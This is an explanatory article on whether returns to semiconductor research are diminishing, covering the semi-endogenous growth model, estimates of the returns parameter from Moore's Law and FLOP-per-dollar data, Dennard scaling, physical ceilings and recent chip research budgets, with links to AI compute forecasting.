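# Diminishing returns to chip research as hardware nears physical limits

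## How research effort is linked to chip progress

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electrical circuit built from transistors, tiny switches that number in the billions on a modern processor. Chips have improved exponentially since the early 1970s, while the companies that design and manufacture them have put ever more money and labour into research. Economists treat the research as the cause of the improvement and ask how much improvement a given increase in research produces. That return must eventually shrink toward nothing, because a transistor cannot be smaller than the atoms in it and because any given way of computing uses some minimum of energy. It is much harder to establish when the decline starts, partly because people use "diminishing returns" for at least three different claims.

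AI forecasters study this question because training an AI system takes a very large number of calculations, and cheaper computation is one of the inputs to more capable AI. In Tom Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the effective computation behind the largest training run is the product of three quantities: the efficiency of the software, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys, and the dollars spent. Their growth rates add up, so if chips stopped improving, the total would grow only at the combined rate of software and spending. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) sets out Ajeya Cotra's 2020 projections, in which all three begin by growing at about 28 percent a year, so hardware at first supplies a third of the growth. Once spending on a training run reaches 1 percent of US GDP, its growth drops to 3 percent a year, and hardware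 then supplies nearly half of the total growth for as long as chips and software keep up their earlier pace.

### Four measures of a better chip

Transistor density is the number of transistors on a given area of chip. Of the usual measures, it is the closest to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A second measure is speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step. FLOP per dollar (FLOP/$) is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys. It depends on the chip's speed, its price and how long it is assumed to stay in use, which is two years in the data Davidson uses. FLOP per joule (FLOP/J) is how much computation a chip performs with a joule of energy.

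For a long time, the choice between these measures of chip progress made little difference. *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) shows that the transistor count, energy efficiency and speed of general-purpose processors rose roughly together until about 2005, after which speed fell behind. Smaller transistors each use less power, but they don't make a chip faster by themselves. Designers have to use the extra transistors for memory or more processing cores, and software then has to make use of these.

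Speed can also increase faster than transistor density. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks, so AI developers who moved to them from general-purpose processors got far more useful computation than one would expect from the increase in transistor count.

If transistor density stopped improving, FLOP/$ would still rise, at least for a while. Cotra's 2020 report, as Heim summarises it, describes how FLOP/$ might rise about 144-fold in some twenty years. Better transistors account for only a factor of three, and chip designs for deep learning add a factor of six. The remaining factor of eight comes from three doublings, as manufacturers spread their research costs over longer production runs, buyers spread the purchase price over a longer useful life, and the industry gains from scale and specialisation. Two of these doublings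 happen because chips improve more slowly.

Physical limits on energy most directly constrain FLOP/J, but they also limit computation per dollar through the price of electricity. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, so even if chips were free, a dollar could buy at most 36 million times the computation that one joule yields. Cheaper electricity would raise that cap without any change in the chips.

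### From research effort to performance

The usual tool for relating research to results is the semi-endogenous growth model. Stanford economist Charles Jones introduced its central equation in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies, and other researchers have since applied it to single technologies, including computer hardware. Growth in the model is "endogenous" because it comes from research done within the economy. It is only "semi-endogenous" because the number of researchers has to keep growing to sustain a constant rate of growth.

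Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives two equivalent forms of the equation. With a constant θ to settle the units, one of them is:

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^φ

Here A is performance on the chosen measure, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research effort per year. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means that existing knowledge makes researchers more productive, while a negative φ means that the easy discoveries have been made and the next one is harder. The model requires φ to be below 1, since at exactly 1 a constant research effort would produce the same percentage improvement every year indefinitely.

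The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication, as when two laboratories work on the same problem at the same time and one of them adds nothing. With λ = 1, there is no duplication, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate by only about 41 percent.

The equation is about speed, and what one wants is the level of performance that a given amount of research produces. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve it by moving everything that involves A to one side and adding up over time. Take λ = 1, and write C for the research that people do between a starting date and now. Then:

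A(now)^(1−φ) − A(start)^(1−φ) = (1−φ) · θ · C

If chips at the start were so much worse than today's that the second term hardly counts, one can drop it, and C becomes the cumulative research input: all the effort that has gone into chips up to now, in inflation-adjusted money or in researcher-years. Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−φ) leaves a simple relation:

A is proportional to C^r, where r = 1/(1−φ)

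This r is the returns parameter. Each time cumulative research doubles, performance doubles r times.

Dropping the starting term can cause a noticeable error. For r = 5, the exponent 1−φ is only 0.2, so after a thousandfold improvement in performance the starting term is still a quarter as large as the term for today. After a millionfold improvement, it is about 6 percent as large. Chips have improved enough since 1970 for the approximation to be tolerable, but it might not be for a younger technology.

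Because chip progress depends on the total research done to date, a burst of new spending takes time to have its full effect. Davidson considers a case in which the growth rate of annual chip research suddenly rises from about 5 percent to 17 percent. Decades of earlier work still make up most of the total, so it takes more than ten years for FLOP/$ to improve at the new rate.

Researchers define r in two ways, which agree only when λ = 1. Erdil and colleagues define it as λ/(1−φ), which equals the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of research effort when both grow exponentially. Davidson defines it as 1/(1−φ) and adjusts the research input for duplication instead. With λ = 0.5 and the same history of chips, his r would be twice theirs. Data from a smooth exponential history cannot determine λ, because they determine only the ratio of λ to 1−φ.

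A more basic difficulty is deciding what research to count in C. Davidson counts global semiconductor research, roughly $70–80 billion a year at the time he wrote, but notes that one could include all research on computing and electronics, at around $400 billion, or only the design of AI chips. A narrow category in a young field often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in the input means a lower r for the same progress in chips. Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a rapid increase in funding raises researchers' wages. Erdil and colleagues find that the data can do little to resolve these problems, since often no available measure of research input fits the record of progress significantly better than the assumption that research effort has no effect at all. That assumption is implausible, but the result suggests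 treating any particular value of r as a rough guide.

### What each doubling costs

The solved equation gives the research effort needed to double performance. Going from A to 2A takes effort proportional to (2A)^(1−φ) − A^(1−φ), which is itself proportional to A^(1−φ). The next doubling starts from 2A, so it takes 2^(1−φ) times as much effort. Since 1−φ is 1/r, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times the effort of the one before. The starting term cancels out, so the rule is exact within the model.

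When r = 0.5, performance is proportional to the square root of cumulative research. If chips took 100 units of research to reach their present performance, doubling that performance takes 300 more, for a total of 400. Doubling it again takes another 1,200, for a total of 1,600, which is four times as much added research as the first doubling.

| Returns parameter r | Exponent φ | Effort for each doubling, relative to the one before | Increase in cumulative research for ten doublings of performance |
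|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0.81 | about 1.14 times | about 3.8-fold |
| 1 | 0 | 2 times | 1,024-fold |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 times | about a million-fold |
| 0.1 | −9 | 1,024 times | about 10^30-fold |

The top row uses Davidson's central estimate for chips, which is based on recent GPU prices. The return to research it implies is high compared with the wider economy. Jones estimates that 1−φ is about 3 for US productivity as a whole, assuming λ = 1. That makes r about a third, so each doubling of productivity takes eight times as much research as the last.

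In the top row, φ is positive, meaning that earlier discoveries help researchers, but each doubling still takes more research effort than the last because it is a bigger step. Going from 1 to 2 adds one unit of performance, while going from 512 to 1,024 adds 512, and the help from past discoveries does not grow quite fast enough to make up for this. Economists who write that ideas are getting harder to find usually count a fixed percentage improvement as one "idea", so they can be right even about a field in which each absolute unit of progress is getting easier.

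### Rising cost, falling returns and a ceiling

The claim that chip research has diminishing returns may mean only that each doubling takes more research effort than the last. This is true at every positive value of r, however high, and does not by itself imply that progress will slow. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, point out that growth can stay steady even when φ is negative, as long as the number of researchers grows exponentially. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate into the number of researchers and the productivity of each, and find that productivity has dropped sharply. In the model, productivity also falls as performance rises while r stays constant.

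The claim that r itself is falling is stronger than the claim that each doubling of chip performance requires more research than the last. If r falls, the research required for each doubling grows by an increasing factor, which may be 1.14 for a while, then perhaps 1.5, and later 2. Showing this requires comparing r in different periods. A slowdown in chip progress is not enough evidence, because performance also grows more slowly at constant r when cumulative research grows more slowly, and Davidson notes that this has happened in semiconductors. His own forecast assumes both that doublings require increasing amounts of research and that r declines as chips improve. He presents the declining r as an additional, conservative adjustment.

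A ceiling is the highest value that a performance measure can reach, given physics or a stated technology, and headroom is the factor between today's performance and that value. The equation with a fixed φ has no ceiling. If A is proportional to C^r, then enough research will take performance past any level, even at r = 0.1. Fernald and Jones acknowledge that economists use this form for convenience, and that its past shape may be a poor guide to the future. They suggest that discoveries might instead start to get easier after some point, come in waves as new general-purpose technologies arrive, or run out altogether, so that further research yields nothing.

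Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others. For example, returns could fall from r = 5 to r = 1 and stay there even if there is no ceiling. A ceiling could also exist when measurements of r have shown no change.

### Why a ceiling forces r to zero

The only firm connection is that a ceiling on chip performance prevents r from staying above any positive number indefinitely. If the best possible chip is 1,000 times better than today's, just under ten doublings of performance remain. If r never dropped below 0.1, each doubling of cumulative research would bring at least a tenth of a doubling in performance. After a hundred doublings of research, performance would be at least 1,024 times today's, which is above the ceiling. The same reasoning rules out any other positive minimum for r, although a smaller minimum takes more doublings to reach the contradiction. An invention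 could still raise r for a time, but the total gains cannot take performance past the ceiling. In the original equation, φ has to fall without limit, so a model with a constant φ cannot contain a ceiling.

How much this matters in practice depends on the current value of r. If r were already 0.1, using up the thousandfold headroom would take a hundred doublings of cumulative research, or roughly a 10^30-fold increase. No economy will ever pay for that, so chip progress would in effect end long before reaching physical limits. If r is 5.2, less than a fourfold increase in cumulative research would use up the same headroom. High returns today are therefore a reason to expect chips to reach the physical ceiling sooner.

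The physical limit on chip progress depends on the technology. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that FLOP/J could improve by about two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) within the current chip paradigm, and by about six with technology that approaches Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. Research on today's kind of chip could therefore reach its limit while research on another kind still produced large gains. This has happened before, as computing moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits.

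None of this determines when r begins to fall. Two hypothetical histories could both start at r = 5, with room for ten doublings of performance. In one, r stays at 5 for two doublings of cumulative research, then drops to zero because chips have reached the ceiling. In the other, r halves with every doubling of research, so performance doubles 5 times, then 2.5 times, then 1.25 times, approaching the same ceiling without reaching it. After the first doubling of research, chips are 32 times better in both histories, and an economist with only those data could not tell which history was under way. After the second, chips are 1,024 times better than at the start in the abrupt history and about 181 times better in the gradual one.

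## Moore's Law and the growing number of researchers behind it

Estimating r requires a record of chip progress and a record of the research that produced it. Bloom and colleagues assembled both for 1971 to 2014 and found that keeping up Moore's Law took about 18 times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the start. In the semi-endogenous model, these figures give an r of about 5, which is unusually high, and they are compatible with an r that never changed. The increase in research effort therefore does not by itself show that chips were running out of room to improve.

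### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of performance divided by the number of researchers:

research productivity = (dA/dt)/A ÷ S

Here A is performance and S is the effective number of researchers. Many models of economic growth assume this ratio is constant, which means φ = 1. If that were true of chips, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate. By 2014, the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling about every six weeks instead of every two years.

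They measure A by the number of transistors on a computer's central processor. They call this density, although a count per chip can also rise because the chip gets larger. They chose the transistor count over computation per watt or the cost of computing because it is the original form of Moore's Law. It also suits the input data, since companies often treat the next doubling as an explicit target for their research.

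Doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues assume this rate held throughout, rather than estimating it for each period, because the historical record is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The 18-fold rise in research effort therefore implies an 18-fold fall in research productivity. That is a fall of 6.8 percent a year, which halves research productivity roughly every ten years.

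### Counting the researchers

Companies publish their research spending, which includes equipment and materials. Bloom and colleagues divide this spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of skilled people the budget could have hired. Without this step, research productivity would appear to fall even in an economy where it was constant, because wages rise with technology. Dividing by a wage also partly adjusts for talent, because if companies hire the best researchers first and pay later recruits less, each later recruit adds less to the count.

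The data cover 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. They therefore include research on new production tools, but they exclude what chip makers pay for tools and factories.

A harder problem is that chip companies also research things other than fitting more transistors onto a processor. Semiconductor patents fell from 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8 percent by 2010. In their "narrow" series, Bloom and colleagues multiply each company's research spending by the share of its patents in the semiconductor class. In their "broad" series, they count all the research of specialised chip companies and use patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms, such as Micron, that focus on memory or on chips for cars and televisions.

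| Research included | Rise in effective research, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.2 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and newer firms halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| Broad, conglomerates and newer firms halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |

The last column assumes no duplication of research and divides the doublings of the transistor count by the doublings of research effort.

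The narrow series addresses the objection that research has spread over more goals, and it cuts the multiple from 18 to 8. That makes the returns look better, since less research accounts for the same progress. But patent shares are only a rough guide to how companies divide their research spending. A company that started patenting its software heavily would seem to have moved away from chips even if no engineer had changed jobs.

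Intel's 347-fold increase is misleading for a different reason. In 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4 percent of the research in the industry-wide estimate, so the increase mostly reflects its own rise to prominence.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they would overstate the growth in research if they had missed much of the early work. To reduce this risk, they include companies that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. If they had missed half of the research done in 1971, the true multiple would be 9 and r would be about 6.8. The wage adjustment could also make them overstate this growth. If the average graduate has become less able as more people attend college, the wage of an equally able graduate has risen faster than the data show. They repeated the calculations with GDP per person in place of the wage and got similar results.

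The series also omits ideas from outside the industry, such as a discovery in materials science that improves chips but doesn't appear in any chip company's research budget. Bloom and colleagues reply that such help would raise measured research productivity, so it can't explain the decline. This supports their main claim well, but it supports any particular value of r less well. If outside research grew faster than the companies' own, total research input grew faster than the series shows, and the true r is lower than 5.

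### From an 18-fold increase to r = 5

Bloom and colleagues write β (beta) for what the equation in the previous section calls 1−φ. If no research is duplicated, r is 1/β. When performance and research effort both grow at steady rates, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in performance. For chips, research productivity fell 6.8% a year and performance grew 35% a year, so β is about 0.2 and r is about 5.

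Counting doublings gives the same answer. At one doubling every two years, the transistor count doubled 21.5 times in the 43 years from 1971 to 2014. Research increased 18-fold, which is 4.17 doublings, so the transistor count doubled about 5.2 times for each doubling of research. Davidson's central estimate in the *Takeoff speeds report* is also 5.2, but he reuses the input data from this paper, so the match is not independent confirmation.

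This calculation uses the growth of yearly research, but r describes the response to cumulative research. Yearly and cumulative research grow at the same rate only if research has been growing steadily for a long time, and Erdil and colleagues note that the two rates may take time to converge. This could matter because the chip industry was young in 1971. If research had been growing steadily, the total before 1971 would equal about 15 years of research at the 1971 level. If the total was only 5 years' worth, cumulative research rose about 52-fold by 2014, and r was about 3.8.

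Duplication affects the result less than one might expect. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations, partly because the wage adjustment already discounts less talented recruits, and partly because a gradual expansion should cause less duplication than a sudden one. They also try λ = 3/4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same value, at which a hundredfold increase in research effort over one year has the effect of only about a 30-fold speed-up. For chips, λ = 3/4 reduces the fall in research productivity from 18-fold to about 9-fold. It raises r to about 6.9 on Davidson's definition and leaves it at 5.2 on the definition that Erdil and colleagues use.

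### Chips compared with crops, medicine and firms

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the US economy as a whole, but Bloom and colleagues still find unusually high returns to chip research. Among the cases for which they can calculate β, chips have the smallest positive value and so the highest r.

| Case | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
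| Transistor count | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | about 5 |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 11.1% | 0.9 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4% to 7.3% | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 0.14 to 0.22 |

The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting research, one covering only work on better seeds and the other also including crop protection. Cotton is an exception to the pattern, with an r of 0.4 on the seed measure but slightly rising research productivity on the wider one.

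In the model, doubling cumulative research on chips multiplies the transistor count by about 37. Doubling corn yields takes almost 150 times as much cumulative research, at the lower estimate. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand drove this growth, since better computers are useful in almost every industry and companies were willing to accept falling research productivity to get them.

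They do not calculate β for medicine, where they measure progress in years of life saved instead of percentage growth. The medical data show that research productivity does not always fall. In cancer research, it rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these cases along with evidence from other papers, and the record supports the qualified claim in its title.

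The comparison between chips and crops depends partly on units. If transistors shrink to half their width and half their length, four times as many fit in the same area. Measuring progress by transistor width would therefore give one doubling where Bloom and colleagues count two, and an r of about 2.6. That is still far above the figures for crops, but an r for chips is meaningful only if A is defined.

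This is also the most serious form of the objection that density is not performance. Users care about computation, and the amount they get from a given number of transistors has changed with chip design. The r for useful performance would be half as large if performance grew as the square root of the transistor count, and above 5 if it grew faster than the transistor count. Bloom and colleagues partly address this in the published version of their paper by replacing the transistor count with the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity, a measure of how much output it gets from given inputs. Research productivity still falls by a factor of 5 to 13, depending on which research they include. That supports their claim of a decline but doesn't give the r for FLOP/$ or FLOP/J.

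They also give a general reason to doubt that better measurement of output would reverse the result. In their cases, research inputs typically double every 10 to 15 years, so the growth rate of output would have to double just as often for research productivity to stay constant. Adding back, say, one percentage point of unmeasured growth every year would not come close to making up the difference.

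In absolute terms, chip researchers became far more productive. The transistor count rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so each effective researcher in 2014 was adding roughly 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition of an idea for convenience, and say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" One can calculate r without deciding what counts as an idea.

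### Patents, ideas and growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Bloom and colleagues infer a shortage of new ideas from disappointing growth without observing the ideas. The 2026 paper uses patents as a direct, if incomplete, measure of ideas and matches them to US Census Bureau records of firms from 1977 to 2021.

They find that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. Within a given firm, a 1 percent increase in research spending was associated with about 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more at the end. The link between a firm's patents and the growth of its sales per worker did not weaken. But the growth that remained after they accounted for patents fell. They suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, and mention regulation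 and market structure as other influences on growth.

This is a substantial objection for the economy as a whole, but it has less force for chips. The data cover firms of every kind, and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent to 12 percent over the period, so the average is weak evidence about chip makers. Fort and colleagues also find that patents per research dollar declined among listed companies, the group whose accounts Bloom and colleagues use to measure research spending, although measures adjusted for patent quality rose. Output for chips is also measured in transistor counts, a technical result, rather than in sales, which regulation or weak competition can hold down without making a firm's inventions any worse.

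A patent also doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. Suppose that companies get twice as many patents per dollar, but the next doubling of the transistor count requires four times as many patents as the last one did. That doubling costs twice as much, even though ideas, measured by patents, have become cheaper.

Fort and colleagues also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute a temporary decline in measured research productivity to the growing number of people less suited to research who move into it. Something similar may well have happened in the chip industry as its research expanded 18-fold. The wage adjustment should account for part of this effect, but only to the extent that pay reflects ability.

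Their criticism of the equation itself applies more directly. They observe that one can always fit the data by choosing a different β for each industry and period. For chips, Bloom and colleagues have one growth rate for output and one for research, and any two positive growth rates will produce some value of r. So r = 5 summarises what happened between 1971 and 2014, but the calculation gives no independent reason to expect the same value afterwards.

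### Why rising effort does not reveal a ceiling

Bloom and colleagues report that the transistor count doubled every two years while research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. Both trends follow if r stays at 5.2 and research effort doubles every 10.3 years. The paper's result therefore supports the claim that each doubling of the transistor count takes more research than the last, but not that r is falling or that a limit is near.

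The result does not rule those claims out either, because an average over 43 years can hide a change. If research effort had tripled in the first half of the period and grown sixfold in the second, the total increase would still be 18-fold. With transistor counts doubling every two years throughout, r would have been about 6.8 in the first half and 4.2 in the second.

Assuming steady growth in output makes such a change harder to find. Bloom and colleagues point out that any recent slowdown in Moore's Law would only strengthen their finding. They are right, because slower progress from the same research means lower research productivity. But holding growth at 35 percent a year removes information about whether and when progress slowed, which someone looking for a ceiling needs.

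Even a clear slowdown would need to be compared with the research data, because slower growth in research could cause one without any physical limit. If annual research effort had stopped growing in 2014 and r had stayed at 5.2, cumulative research would have taken about 15 years to double, instead of 10, and another 30 years to double again. The transistor count would have doubled every 2.9 years on average during the first period and every 5.8 years during the second.

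## Returns to chip research estimated from prices, 1970 to today

Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 5 for the number of transistors on a chip. AI forecasters mostly want r for FLOP/$, which also depends on chip design and on what sellers charge. In section 4 of the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates a similar central value for this r, 5.2. But his estimates for different periods range from 4.3 to 7.1, and the lowest is for 2008 to 2018. One would expect r to fall if chips were nearing physical limits, so it matters whether the drop is real and what caused it.

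### How Davidson gets 5.2

Davidson bases his research input on the semiconductor spending that Bloom and colleagues collected, using the version of their narrow, patent-weighted series that includes makers of production equipment. He extends the series beyond 2015 at its recent growth rate, adjusts it for inflation and adds up the years to get cumulative research. Bloom and colleagues divided spending by graduates' pay instead of adjusting for inflation. If that pay has risen faster than prices, Davidson's input grows faster than theirs, which lowers his r.

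He measures output in FLOP/$ and has only three values for the long period, for 1970, 2008 and 2018. He takes them from Cotra's 2020 report, which forecasters call Bio Anchors. For GPUs, he uses a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It lists the speed per dollar, in 32-bit arithmetic, of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021.

| Period | Returns parameter r | Yearly growth of FLOP/$ | Yearly growth of cumulative research |
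|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| All chips, 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| All chips, 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

These are continuous growth rates, like the 35 percent a year for Moore's Law in the previous section. To get r, Davidson divides the growth rate of FLOP/$ by the growth rate of cumulative research. For GPUs, r is 28 divided by 5.4, or 5.2. Counting doublings gives the same answer. In ten years at these rates, FLOP/$ rises about 16-fold, or 4 doublings, while cumulative research rises 1.7-fold, or 0.78 of a doubling. The GPU row has the same research growth as the row for 2008 to 2018 even though it covers more years, so the second decimal place of any of these figures means little.

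Davidson takes the GPU figure as his median estimate of r today because it is recent and AI developers mostly use GPUs. He thinks r could be higher if returns go back to their long-run level, or lower if they are worse now than between 2008 and 2018. He describes the numbers in this part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". His simulation then lowers r as chips approach physical limits.

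Whether r is 4.3 or 7.1 moderately affects conclusions about AI. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) uses a hardware r of 5, taken from Bloom and colleagues' work on Moore's Law. In its model, economic growth becomes explosive once a weighted sum of the shares of each kind of work that AI has automated passes 1, and the share for hardware research is weighted by its r. With r at 5, automating a fifth of hardware research tasks would be enough by itself. The required share would be 14 percent with r at 7.1 and 23 percent with r at 4.3. The model has no ceiling on chip performance, so a sustained fall in r toward zero would matter far more than the choice among these values.

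### Why r might have dropped after 2008

FLOP/$ grew by 61 percent a year before 2008 and by 23 percent a year afterwards. A lower r explains less than half of this slowdown. Cumulative research also grew more slowly, because companies once increased their research spending by about 10 percent a year and later by only about 4 percent. If r had stayed at its earlier value, the later growth in cumulative research, 5.4 percent a year, would have increased FLOP/$ by about 39 percent a year. Slower growth in research therefore accounts for 22 percentage points of the 38-point slowdown, and a lower r for the other 16.

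Those 16 points could partly come from an error in the data. The estimate for 2008 to 2018 uses only two values of FLOP/$, one at each end, and the second is about ten times the first. If the true value for 2008 was half of what Davidson used, r would be 5.5 for the later period and 7.0 for the earlier one, and more than half of the gap would disappear. An error of nearly a factor of four would be needed to remove the whole gap.

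Chips on sale at the same time can differ by more than that. In a later analysis of AI chip sales, Epoch AI estimates that one of Google's chips offered almost six times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's H100 in the last quarter of 2025. The choice of product to represent each year therefore matters a great deal. The GPU data are much less open to this problem, and using them closes about a third of the gap between 4.3 and 7.1.

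A change in how transistors behave could explain most of the drop. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. If they make every dimension 1.4 times smaller, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Each one switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power, so the whole chip uses no more power than before. This pattern is called Dennard scaling. While it lasted, each doubling of transistor density could yield up to 2.8 times as much computation from the same chip area and power.

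Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. At low voltages a transistor doesn't switch off fully, and current leaks through it. With voltage nearly constant, faster switching produced more heat than a chip could get rid of, so clock speeds levelled off. Heim describes this split around 2005, when processors kept gaining transistors but speed fell behind.

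A 2.8-fold gain is one and a half doublings, and a twofold gain is one. If research kept raising transistor density as before, at the same cost per unit of area, losing the extra speed would cut r for FLOP/$ by a third, from 7.1 to about 4.8. This calculation is idealised, because designers never turned every extra transistor into useful arithmetic, the cost of a given area of chip changed, and Dennard scaling had already ended a few years before 2008. But it shows that losing a single source of improvement could produce a drop of roughly the right size. The cause was a physical limit on voltage, not on computation as such. It took away one kind of gain and gives no particular reason to expect r to keep falling.

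Rising profit margins are a weaker explanation. They may account for some of the 16 points, but hardly all of them. FLOP/$ depends on the price of a chip, so it grows more slowly when sellers raise prices relative to their costs, even if the technology improves just as fast. For this to account for all 16 points, prices would have had to rise almost fivefold relative to production costs between 2008 and 2018. A company whose gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 40 percent in 2008 would have needed one of about 88 percent in 2018.

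The choice of which research to count could also distort the comparison. Davidson counts semiconductor research, which came to about $80 billion in 2022. He also considers a broader category that includes electronics and materials, and a narrower one limited to AI chips, perhaps a few billion dollars a year when he wrote. He thinks the narrow category is more relevant to short forecasts, because engineers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI fairly quickly, and the broad one is more relevant to long forecasts, because progress eventually depends on inventing new kinds of computing. His simulation uses semiconductor research throughout, so he suspects that it underestimates progress in the short term and overestimates it in the long term.

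This choice could explain the whole drop in r only if the relevant research grew by about 3.2 percent a year from 2008 to 2018, instead of 5.4 percent. A very broad category of research might have grown that slowly. Research on AI chips probably grew faster than 5.4 percent, and counting only that research would put r for the period below 4.3.

An early approach to the ceiling could still explain the fall in r. Davidson did not investigate how long the current technology can keep improving, and he extrapolates from the past relationship between research and results. But if this explanation is right, r should have kept falling after 2018 as chips got closer to the ceiling, whereas the end of Dennard scaling does not imply a continued fall.

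### The penalty for parallel research

The estimate of 5.2 does not adjust for duplicated research, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. To adjust for it, Davidson would raise each year's research spending to the power λ, the exponent for duplication in the growth equation. With λ = 0.5, four times the spending in a year counts as only twice the research.

The adjusted input grows more slowly, so the estimate of r is higher. At steady growth rates, λ = 0.5 raises Davidson's estimate from 5.2 to about 10.4.

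*GATE* (2025), a paper on a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a much heavier penalty, with a central λ of 0.14 for money spent on hardware research. This is the λ of 0.4 for human labour that Erdil and colleagues estimated from the chess program Stockfish, multiplied by 0.35 on the assumption that the supply of research labour responds only weakly to extra money. Applied to Davidson's data, a λ of 0.14 would give an r of about 37. The range for λ in *GATE* extends up to 1, which would mean no penalty.

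A high r of this kind does not imply that a surge in funding would speed progress much. If annual spending doubled overnight, chips would at first improve twice as fast with λ = 1, but only 10 percent faster with λ = 0.14. Davidson also notes that a larger penalty lengthens the delay before progress settles at its new rate. Both sets of assumptions fit the same history of steady growth, but their forecasts differ greatly when spending changes abruptly.

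The penalty explains little of the drop from 7.1 to 4.3, because it reduces the growth of research input by similar proportions before and after 2008. Both estimates of r therefore rise, and the ratio between them stays about the same.

### Research budgets since 2022

For 2022, *GATE* lists research spending of $17.5 billion at Intel, $5.5 billion at the chip manufacturer TSMC, $5.3 billion at NVIDIA, $5 billion at AMD and $3.4 billion at ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. To estimate the world total, the paper assumes that about 100 companies do significant research and that their spending follows a Zipf distribution, in which the second-largest budget is half of the largest, the third-largest is a third of it, and so on. With Intel at the top, the sum is about $90 billion. The model uses $100 billion and allows for a tenfold error in either direction. Davidson's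 estimate of $80 billion is close, though neither figure is precise.

Research spending has grown unevenly across the supply chain. Davidson finds that from 2016 to 2021 it rose by 19 percent a year after inflation at NVIDIA and 17 percent at ASML, but by only 4 to 5 percent at TSMC, which was increasing its spending on factories and equipment much faster. The AI boom has since widened the gap between NVIDIA and the rest of the 2022 list. According to its annual accounts, NVIDIA spent $8.7 billion on research in the financial year that ended in January 2024, $12.9 billion the next year and $18.5 billion the year after. NVIDIA (2026) reports spending another $7.1 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 64 percent from a year earlier. That rate amounts to $28 billion a year, about a third of Davidson's total for the whole industry in 2022.

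NVIDIA's research budget pays for networking equipment, software and tools for robotics as well as chips. It doesn't cover the manufacturing research behind those chips, for which NVIDIA relies on TSMC and ASML. The budget therefore includes some research that doesn't raise FLOP/$ and leaves out some that does.

### Estimating r for 2023 to 2025

The most recent trend comes from Epoch AI's analysis of sales of 24 AI chips, which divides the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Expressed as a continuously compounded rate, as in Davidson's table, the growth is about 40 percent a year, with a range of 31 to 51 percent.

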